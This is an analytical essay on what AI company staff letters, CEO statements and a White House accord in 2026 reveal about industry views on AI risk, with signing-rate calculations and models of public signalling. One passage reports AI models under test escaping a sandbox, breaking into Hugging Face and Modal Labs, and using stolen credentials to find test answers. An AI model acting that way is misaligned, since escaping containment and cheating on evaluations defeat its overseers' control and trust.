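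A founder's current opinions may also differ from those he held when he entered the field. In a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), about a decade before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei objected to comparing work on AI risk to defusing a bomb. He thought that "there may or may not be a bomb", and that if there was one, it might look very different from what people expected. He sounded much less sure of the danger than he did in later interviews.

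The unilateralist's curse can affect even founders who are very worried about AI, because they also have to judge how much good their own company will do. Suppose a new safety-minded company would not change the overall risk, because its research would lower the risk exactly as much as the extra competition would raise it. Five potential founders estimate that the company would change the risk by +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4 points. Only the two who expect the risk to fall will start the company, and both are mistaken. Leaders who enter the industry this way could be right about how dangerous AI is but too confident that their own company makes it safer.

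## The July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The lists of risk estimates mostly quote founders, chief executives and famous scientists. In July 2026 more than a thousand lesser-known employees of AI companies, and some of their bosses, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter about the speed of AI development. Only people who worked at frontier AI companies could sign, so outsiders know roughly how many people were eligible, which is rare for an open letter, and can estimate what share of each company's staff signed.

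### The request and its timing

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They used "automated AI development" to mean AI systems doing the research that produces better AI. According to the letter, the leading companies believe they could be close to that point, and progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow them all down together.

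Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the models got out of a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the models also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

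The break-in was probably not the signatories' only reason. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The letter doesn't mention Hugging Face, and only one of the 70 comments signatories posted by the end of the first day does. In many more, signatories blame the race between companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan he guessed that many people in the labs felt a general unease with several causes. The incident may well have made staff more willing to sign, but nobody had asked them to sign the same letter in June, so there is no earlier count to compare with July's.

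### Who signed on the first day

The letter launched with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had more than 1,290 within days (Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). By then, the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist.

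About 86% of the people who had signed by 2 August were on the list at launch, so the organisers had collected most of the signatures privately. Every employee was eligible, but only those who had heard about the letter from a colleague or an organiser could be among the first 1,134.

A user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved a copy of the first day's list. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counts 867 people who gave their names and 267 who did not. The table divides them by employer.

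| Employer | Signatories | Named | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 405 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 272 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 124 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 51 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 15 | 3 | 17% |
| Total | 1,134 | 867 | 267 | 24% |

The "others" row includes people at Microsoft, Amazon, the French developer Mistral and several start-ups, so the organisers evidently interpreted "frontier AI company" loosely. It also seems to include three leaders whose employers' names are written slightly differently, such as Meta's chief scientist, listed under "Meta AI".

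Nearly a quarter of the letter's signatories withheld their names. In 2024, four of the five current employees who signed "A Right to Warn" withheld theirs, which suggests that staff saw the new letter as much safer to sign.

Google's signatories were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to stay anonymous, too large a gap to be chance. They may have been more nervous about their employer, since OpenAI had officially endorsed the letter and Google apparently had not, but that can't be the whole explanation. Meta had not endorsed it either, and its signatories were no more likely than OpenAI's to stay anonymous. Anthropic's were somewhat more likely than OpenAI's to do so, although their chief executive had signed. Some people may have wanted to avoid journalists or abuse from strangers, and the most nervous staff at Meta may not have signed.

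### Signing rates at three companies

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the number of signatories at each of three companies by its employee count on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing rate | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
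| Signatories | 546 | 350 | 199 |
| Headcount on LinkedIn | 5,567 | 10,473 | 10,219 |

Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's website for each company's name. That method could also count company names in the comments, but any error is small. With akrolsmir's counts from the same day, the rates would be 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%.

The headcounts are less reliable. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so a company's total can include contractors and former employees who haven't updated theirs, and it leaves out staff who don't use the site. The OpenAI figure looks much too high. Fortune (2026) cited a report that the company had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to expand to about 8,000. TrueUp, a site that collects data on technology companies, lists 7,000 employees for July, which would raise OpenAI's signing rate to 5%.

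Anthropic's LinkedIn figure is closer to other estimates. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* put the company's staff at roughly 5,000 around June, which would make its signing rate about 11%. With these alternative headcounts, Anthropic's staff signed at a little over twice the rate of OpenAI's, instead of three times.

The Google DeepMind rate has a different fault, because Trask divided the number of signatories from all of Google by the number of staff at DeepMind alone. Most of these signatories gave their employer only as "Google". Some probably work at DeepMind, as Neel Nanda does, but at least one works at Google Cloud. If LinkedIn's headcount is right, the DeepMind rate was at most 1.9% that evening, and if only half of the 199 Google signatories worked there, it was about 1%. Google as a whole has well over 100,000 employees, and fewer than 0.2% of them signed.

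All three rates also cover every kind of employee. The signatories include recruiters and sales staff, though most of those who gave a job title had technical jobs. If, hypothetically, 2,000 of Anthropic's 5,567 staff were technical and 400 of the 546 signatories were among them, the signing rate would be 20% for technical staff and 4% for everyone else. Anyone who wants to know what researchers think would need the rate for technical staff, which can't be calculated from any published headcount.

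### From signing rates to opinions

A signing rate is the product of two unknown quantities:

share who signed = share who agree × share of those who agree who signed

If only people who agreed with the letter signed it, at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff agreed. An open letter records only signatures, so it doesn't distinguish staff who objected from staff who agreed but didn't sign. The share who agreed could therefore be anywhere from 9.8% to 100%.

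Narrowing that range requires assuming what share of the people who agreed with the letter signed it. If half of them signed, about a fifth of Anthropic's staff agreed with the letter, and if one in five signed, about half of the staff agreed. The table shows the same calculation for all three companies, using Trask's figures.

| Share of those who agree who signed | Agreement at Anthropic | Agreement at OpenAI | Agreement at Google DeepMind |
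|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 in 5 | 49% | 17% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 98% | 33% | 19% |
| 1 in 20 | impossible | 67% | 39% |
| 1 in 50 | impossible | impossible | 97% |

Some combinations are impossible because they would require more than 100% of the staff to agree. At Anthropic, for example, at least 9.8% of the people who agreed must have signed.

Comparing the companies across a row would show that Anthropic's staff are three times as worried as OpenAI's only if people who agreed with the letter were equally likely to sign at both. If half the staff at each company agreed, the data would fit if 20% of those people signed at Anthropic and 7% did at OpenAI. Agreement could therefore be equal if people who agreed were about three times as likely to sign at Anthropic, or a little over twice as likely using the alternative headcounts.

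A larger share of staff could even have agreed with the letter at OpenAI than at Anthropic. If 60% of OpenAI's staff agreed and 6% of those people signed, while 40% of Anthropic's staff agreed and 25% of those signed, the signing rates would be almost the same as the ones Trask found.

Employees of the same company can be far more likely to sign one letter than another. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees (about 91%) signed a letter asking the board to reinstate Altman, whom it had just fired, compared with 3% to 5% for "Pacing the Frontier". The 2023 letter was about the immediate future of their own company, and colleagues could easily notice who had not signed. With a rate that high, the main doubt is how many people signed under pressure.

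Pressure could have affected the 2026 letter too, especially at Anthropic, where Dario Amodei and other leaders had signed. If some people signed to please a manager without agreeing, the share who agreed could be below 9.8%. But 9.8% still holds as a minimum if at least as many people agreed without signing. If one in ten of Anthropic's 546 signatures, or about 55, were insincere, only 55 of the 5,021 people who did not sign, about 1%, would have to agree with the letter to make up for them. The share who agreed was almost certainly higher than 9.8%, though the signatures don't show how much higher.

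The signing rate could be more useful as a check on a future survey. Researchers who survey AI company staff have so far had no outside benchmark for their answers, but they now know that about one in ten people at Anthropic signed this letter. If 30 out of 100 Anthropic employees answering a questionnaire said they had signed, signatories would be three times as common among respondents as in the company. If all 30 and half of the other 70 agreed that the world needs tools for pacing AI, the raw result would be 65%. Weighting signatories at 10% and everyone else at 90% would lower it to 55%. This correction would still miss any difference between the non-signatories who answered the questionnaire and those who ignored it.

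### Seniority and company endorsement

Mowshowitz thinks that the effort to collect signatures focused on senior people and that far more than 4% of the best-known staff signed. The signatories include Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

This hardly affects the signing rates. If 60 of the 100 most senior people at Anthropic signed, the other 486 signatories would still be 8.9% of everyone else. It affects the news coverage much more, because journalists named the leaders. A reader who saw only those names could easily think that most people at these companies had signed.

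Signatures from senior staff and support from the employer also make it safer for junior staff to sign. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and offered to contribute to the US government's work on tools for doing so. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition.

These public endorsements probably came too late to influence most of the people on the first day's list. Anthropic's endorsement mentions that its chief executive had signed, so he, at least, signed before it appeared. But staff may have known earlier that their leaders approved. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the letter, while Axios' other article says that OpenAI itself did. Researchers acting on their own might have pushed for wording that made their managers uncomfortable, whereas the company would have made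 sure that it could accept the wording. In either case, an OpenAI employee who signed was not defying the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so endorsement alone cannot explain why Anthropic's signing rate was two or three times OpenAI's. Amodei signed and Altman did not, which may have encouraged more Anthropic employees to sign. Anthropic may also attract people who are more worried about AI, which would be a difference in opinion rather than in willingness to sign. Either explanation would produce a higher signing rate at Anthropic, so the rates alone cannot distinguish between them.

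Critics doubted the leaders' signatures meant much. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that they could "just stop", and others suspected the big companies of trying to keep out smaller competitors, according to The Next Web. The letter commits no company to anything. Anthropic filed to go public in October, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the filing to mean the company would not pace AI development unless the whole industry did.

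That is consistent with the letter, whose signatories say that competition makes it hard for anyone to slow down alone. It is also what one would expect from a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up. Ordinary employees had less to gain from that credit, so their signatures are better evidence of sincere concern than their leaders'.

### Mild wording and varied beliefs

The letter does not mention extinction. Mowshowitz would have liked it to be more explicit, but he thinks the organisers went about as far as they could without losing signatories. The organisers asked for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, and chose the word "pace" over "pause". They also left the scale of the danger vague, so signatories did not have to endorse a particular view of it.

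Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went through the letter clause by clause and accused it of "softpedaling". The letter begins by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares found this a strange description of a disagreement between experts who put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2% to 20% and experts who put it above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

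He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because the public might take it to mean AI models that escape from tests, while some signatories would mean AI replacing humanity. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that wording too, but expected that many people would not have signed the letter if it had included the word "stop". He agreed that the original phrase was ambiguous, and thought the organisers had made it ambiguous on purpose.

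Vague wording makes a letter better at showing how many people have some concern about AI, but worse at showing what concerns them. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at roughly 40%, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Dean Ball, who objected to the proposed ban on superintelligence in 2025 and has since joined OpenAI, also signed. He had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

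The comments in akrolsmir's copy vary just as widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusted governments with such powerful technology.

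Not all 1,134 signatories supported a slowdown. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

The letter can also make people look less worried than they are. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who warned publicly of extinction six weeks later, signed it as Anthropic employees. Nothing on the July list distinguished them from Hadfield. If asked for a probability of extinction, the signatories might have given answers ranging from under 1% to well over 40%.

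By the end of the first day, only 6% of signatories had explained their reasons in a comment, including five of the 267 who signed anonymously. Those who commented are not a random sample of signatories. People who sign anonymously because they fear for their jobs may also worry that a comment would identify them, so their reasons are the least likely to reach the public.

### Altman, xAI and Meta

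Amodei was the only head of a frontier AI company among the first day's named signatories. Altman was not among them, but he publicly supported the request. The day after the letter came out, he told reporters at the US Capitol that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials and that it was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. He had earlier said on a podcast that pacing might be necessary to give society time to protect itself against new AI capabilities, and he discussed pacing again in September.

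His reasons for not signing are unclear. He may have seen it as a letter for employees, although Amodei signed it, or he may have thought that OpenAI's endorsement covered him. A count of signatures would group him with Mark Zuckerberg, who was publicly arguing against tight control of AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not sign either, though two weeks earlier he had proposed a body to test the most powerful models before their release.

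Nobody on the first day's list, named or anonymous, gave their employer as xAI or its parent company, SpaceX. Mowshowitz called this the only conspicuous absence. It is unlikely to be due to chance. If xAI had 1,000 employees and they signed at the 1.9% rate Trask calculated for Google DeepMind, there would be about 19 signatures. If each person decided independently, the probability of getting none would be less than one in a hundred million.

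But people don't decide independently. A letter that spreads privately between colleagues may never reach a company where the organisers know nobody, and one well-connected employee could make the difference between no signatures and 20. Staff at xAI may also have seen the letter and thought it too risky to sign, or disagreed with it. Musk's opinions don't show which explanation is right, because he supported some form of coordinated slowdown himself in September. Unlike for Anthropic, there is no minimum estimate of the share of xAI staff who agreed with the letter, so it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

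Meta's leaders were divided over the letter. Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist, signed it and commented that society "might not be ready for" the rate of AI progress. The same day, according to Axios, Zuckerberg published his argument that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would guard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. He also told the New York Times that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", The Next Web reported.

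OpenAI endorsed the pacing letter and also signed one supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since someone could want AI to be widely available and still want a way to slow its development in an emergency. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, signed the pacing letter but called deliberate pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need.

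Even so, Zhao and Zuckerberg would leave very different impressions of how worried Meta is. Nobody from the company signed the 2023 extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute counted no current Meta employees among the signatories of its 2025 statement. The 62 Meta signatures on the 2026 letter show that at least some of its staff were worried, though an outsider relying on the earlier statements and Zuckerberg's interviews might have concluded otherwise. The signatures don't show what share of staff were worried, partly because it is unclear which employees to include in the total. Meta's signatories range from AI researchers to a software engineer at Reality Labs, the division that makes its virtual-reality headsets, and Trask did not calculate a rate for the company.

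The comments suggest that Meta's signatories felt more strongly than those elsewhere. They wrote 14 of the 70 comments, although they made up about 5% of the signatories. More than a fifth of them left a comment, compared with about 4% of Anthropic's signatories. Michael Tontchev, who leads Meta's platform for safety tests, wrote one of the 14. He expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and compared facing a rogue one to a chess game that humans would lose.

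One possible reason is that signing took more conviction at a company whose chief executive was arguing the other side. Staff with mild concerns could sign easily at Anthropic but may not have signed at Meta. If so, Meta's few signatures understate how many of its staff have some concern, and the signers' comments overstate how worried a typical colleague is.

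## Company letters and chief executives' statements, July to September 2026

Most people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" did so before the list of names was published. Between July and September 2026, companies and their leaders also took positions publicly, so each could wait to see what the others did.

### The open-weights letter of 24 July

Four days before the staff letter came out, a group of companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which asked US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. The companies admitted that developers lose control of a model after releasing its weights, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). But they thought depending on a few closed models was also risky, since one failure could affect everyone who relied on them.

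Willison notes that Microsoft organised the letter, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia drew the most attention to it by sharing it in his first post on X. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed, and Constantin described the letter as a break with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three absent companies sell access to closed models, so they had the most to gain from restrictions on open ones.

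That interpretation was out of date by the next day, when TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* appeared. Google had also signed by 26 July, according to IT之家's *AI开源公开信签署企业增至50家，包含谷歌、AMD等* (2026).

| Report | Signatories | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin, 24 July | 25 | absent | absent |
| Xinhua, 25 July | 32 | signed | not mentioned |
| IT之家, 26 July | 50 | signed | signed |
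| Willison, 2 August | 235 | signed | not mentioned |

Someone who read only Constantin's article would think OpenAI had refused to sign. Xinhua dated all 32 signatures to the Friday the letter came out, so its article alone would suggest that OpenAI had signed with everyone else.

Only 25 of the 235 organisations that had signed the company letter by 2 August, or 11%, were on its first list of signatories. For the staff letter, the figure was 86%.

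Large AI companies probably heard about the letter earlier than most, so 11% may be too low for them. Of the three frontier companies known to have signed (Meta, OpenAI and Google), one was on the first list. If an observer thought a company equally likely to support or oppose the letter, and expected a third of supporters to sign on the first day, the company's absence that day would lower the probability that it was a supporter from 50% to only 40%.

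OpenAI and Google may have needed more time to get approval. They may also have signed because journalists were treating their absence as hostility to open models. In that case, they would have signed as much to avoid that impression as because they agreed with the text.

Anthropic had still not signed the letter by 2 August. It had published its own position three days after the letter, and Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". But it wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), while the letter's signatories had defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted governments to target only unlawful uses. Anthropic's absence on 2 August is better evidence of disagreement than its absence on 24 July, because by then it had had nine days to sign and had explained where it differed.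 Even so, an observer who knew only that it had not signed would probably have overestimated the disagreement.

### Four statements in nine hours

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four frontier AI companies called for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about how much caution was necessary. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which had alarmed him.

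He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

The table shows when each man made his statement, what he said, and his earlier position. The times and wording come from Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, and from Amodei's essay.

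| Time (US Eastern) | Speaker | Words | Earlier position on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Did not sign the 2023 pause letter, but signed the July 2026 staff letter |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk | "Dario is right" | Signed the 2023 letter, but was not on the July list at launch |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Signed neither, but publicly supported the July request |
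| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis | "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward" | Signed neither, but proposed a body to test models before release |

Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, as Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right*. Berkowitz overlooked this in writing that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

Amodei's essay also helps to explain why he did not sign the pause letter in 2023. He wrote that slowing down "made little sense" that year because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong. If he already thought so then, his decision reflected his view of the timing and not a lack of worry. But he wrote this three years later, and people do not always remember their own reasoning accurately.

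He had already warned in January 2026 of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). As far as the coverage shows, no other company head publicly endorsed that essay within hours.

### How one speaker can bring out the rest

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes a model in which each person acts only after a certain number of others, called that person's threshold, have acted. Granovetter's example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to speaking in public.

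Suppose four executives privately think AI development should slow down. Ana will say so publicly whatever the others do. Ben will speak once one other person has, Carla once two have, and Dev once three have. Ana publishes an essay in the morning, Ben supports her an hour later, Carla and then Dev follow, and by evening all four have spoken.

If Ana had left the industry the year before, Ben would have waited for someone else to go first, and Carla and Dev would have waited for Ben. The public would have heard no warnings instead of four, even though Ben, Carla and Dev would have held the same opinions. Dev's leaving would have mattered much less, because the other three would still have spoken.

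The economist Timur Kuran studied a related problem in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's preferences in public because of social pressure. He argued that it helps explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. Many citizens had hidden their opposition, so even their neighbours did not know how common it was.

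If Ben had spent the previous year telling interviewers that the pace of AI was fine, Ana's essay would seem to have changed his mind, when it had only changed what he was willing to say. The pressure can also make executives sound more worried than they are. Dev might not be worried but issue a warning anyway, because he thinks silence would look reckless after three competitors have spoken. The record would then show four worried executives when only three are worried.

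In September, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all referred to Amodei or his essay, so their statements clearly depended on his. Counting them as four independent observations would exaggerate how much they reveal. If any two of *n* statements have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent statements. Four statements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth only 1.1. Nobody can calculate the real correlation from a single Saturday, but it was well above zero.

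### Whether the same events moved all four

Perhaps the other three men were reacting to the same events as Amodei, not to his essay. All four had seen the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration in AI research. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction four days earlier. They were also under political pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to address AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing a slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

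Altman's earlier statements are the best evidence for this account. In July he said that pacing was in everyone's interest. On the Friday before Amodei's essay came out, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He would probably have said something similar that month without the essay. Hassabis also proposed a testing body before the essay came out, although testing a model before release is not the same as slowing its development.

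The shared events do not explain the timing, however. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in on 21 July, more than seven weeks earlier. Even if Coxon's resignation prompted the statements, and the other three each picked a day at random from 8 to 12 September, the chance of all three picking the same day as Amodei would be 1 in 125. The essay almost certainly determined when they spoke and much of what they said.

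The most plausible explanation is that events gave all four a reason to favour slowing down, and the essay gave three of them an occasion to say so. Musk is the hardest to judge, because his three words of agreement are little evidence of what he would have said without the essay.

Neither account makes the statements independent. Even if all four men were responding to the same break-in and an angry Congress, their statements would have a common cause. Statements from leaders who raised concerns at different times and for different reasons would better show whether concern was spreading through the industry.

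The leaders who did not join in may be more informative. Four competitors had already publicly supported a slowdown, so it was about as safe as it could be for another chief executive to do the same. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg still opposed one, so they were probably not hiding agreement out of fear of speaking first. They could have hidden it for other reasons, such as concern about investors or the White House.

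The safe moment was also short. Two days later President Trump called the fears behind the proposal a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech, who observed on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended their position since. Later that month Altman joined Amodei in urging world leaders to cooperate on governing AI, so his five days of silence had not been a retreat.

### David Sacks's dare

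David Sacks, a former White House official who still advises Trump on AI, doubted the four men's motives. Late on 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

Karpf (2026) raised a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He was willing to grant that Amodei's concern was genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an interest in everyone else slowing down. This interest cannot fully explain the events of that Saturday, because Altman also supported the idea, and Karpf thought OpenAI was losing to Anthropic.

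The companies have since acted on the easiest part of the plan. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had such access. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November, each with a defined scope, which may be narrower than Altman had promised. These measures do not slow anything down by themselves, but they are better evidence of sincerity than a post on X because the companies give up some privacy and let outsiders check their claims.

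*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares until the company could "make confident safety decisions", while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its own share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because companies routinely list every serious risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

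Sacks's test is hard to apply because nobody has agreed what counts as slowing down. Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast" and that pacing did not mean halting training. To judge whether Anthropic had slowed down, an outsider would have to know how quickly it could have released its models with less care. Amodei also thought American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so a company that kept going would not necessarily be insincere.

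### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch and published a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the six industry signatories: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

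They agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and endorsed four kinds of safeguard:

- internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, for example in biology, and stop models from launching cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to make sure the controls work;
- an outside auditor to check them;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

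Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* adds that the controls should cover models during training as well as after release. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face, so controls that applied only after release would not have covered them. The accord is voluntary, and none of the four safeguards requires a company to slow down. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties or timetable.

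Altman and Hassabis had both supported Amodei on 12 September, but neither signed the accord. Brockman signed it for OpenAI and Pichai for Google, so the absence of Altman's and Hassabis's signatures does not show that they objected. Altman was also giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference on the day of the signing.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Their reasons are unclear. About two dozen chief executives attended, so most of the guests' companies did not sign, and some may never have been asked. Microsoft and Amazon could also have joined later, as Google did with the open-weights letter. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous either company thinks AI is.

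Politico, citing five people familiar with the meeting, called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and government officials had helped to shape it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the previous week, where, Stan reports, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

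The accord closely resembles what Zuckerberg had already been saying, that each company should make sure its own models are safe. It is more like a proposal from one side that the other could accept than a midpoint between the companies' views, though a reader who did not know who drafted it might take it for a midpoint.

### The argument behind the accord

The Wall Street Journal reported that the signatories were less united than they looked when they posed with Trump. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) says that Huang and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings just after the group agreed to sign. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest.

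According to a Chinese summary of the Journal's report, 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), Amodei raised safety concerns over lunch, and Zuckerberg answered that the best solution was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice. After lunch, in a smaller group that was finalising the principles with White House staff in the Roosevelt Room, the executives asked Amodei why he talked about AI's abilities and risks in such extreme terms.

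If this account is accurate, the argument was about whether Amodei should warn the public at all. None of the four safeguards covers that question, so the executives could sign the same page without settling it. Using the signatures to measure opinion would put Amodei and Huang in the same group, although they disagree about AI risk more than almost any other two people in the industry.

The disagreement between Huang and Amodei was already public. Fortune (2025) described a "war of words" between them in August 2025, and Huang had said in September 2026 that he wanted no new AI laws. The private exchange mainly adds that other executives shared Huang's irritation and were willing to tell Amodei so in person, though it is unclear how many did.

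Leaks are also selective, because they come from people who choose to talk to reporters. The Journal's anonymous sources were in the room or knew what had happened there. A critic of Amodei might have wanted to show that he was isolated, and an ally that he stood firm under pressure. Neither version would include executives who agreed with him but kept quiet in the meeting.

Amodei made little effort to hide his reservations about the accord, and told reporters the same day that it was only "a start". His public endorsement therefore does not seem to be preference falsification, in which he would have hidden a private view that the policy was too weak. An executive who refused to sign in front of the president would certainly have faced consequences, however. Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start" outside the White House, "and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Sacks,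 by contrast, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

Amodei's later actions suggest that he meant what he told the reporters. That November, he proposed principles for legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). According to Mowshowitz, they include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz 2026). Mowshowitz counted OpenAI among the companies that also wanted to pace development. On 1 December, Terry wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry 2026).
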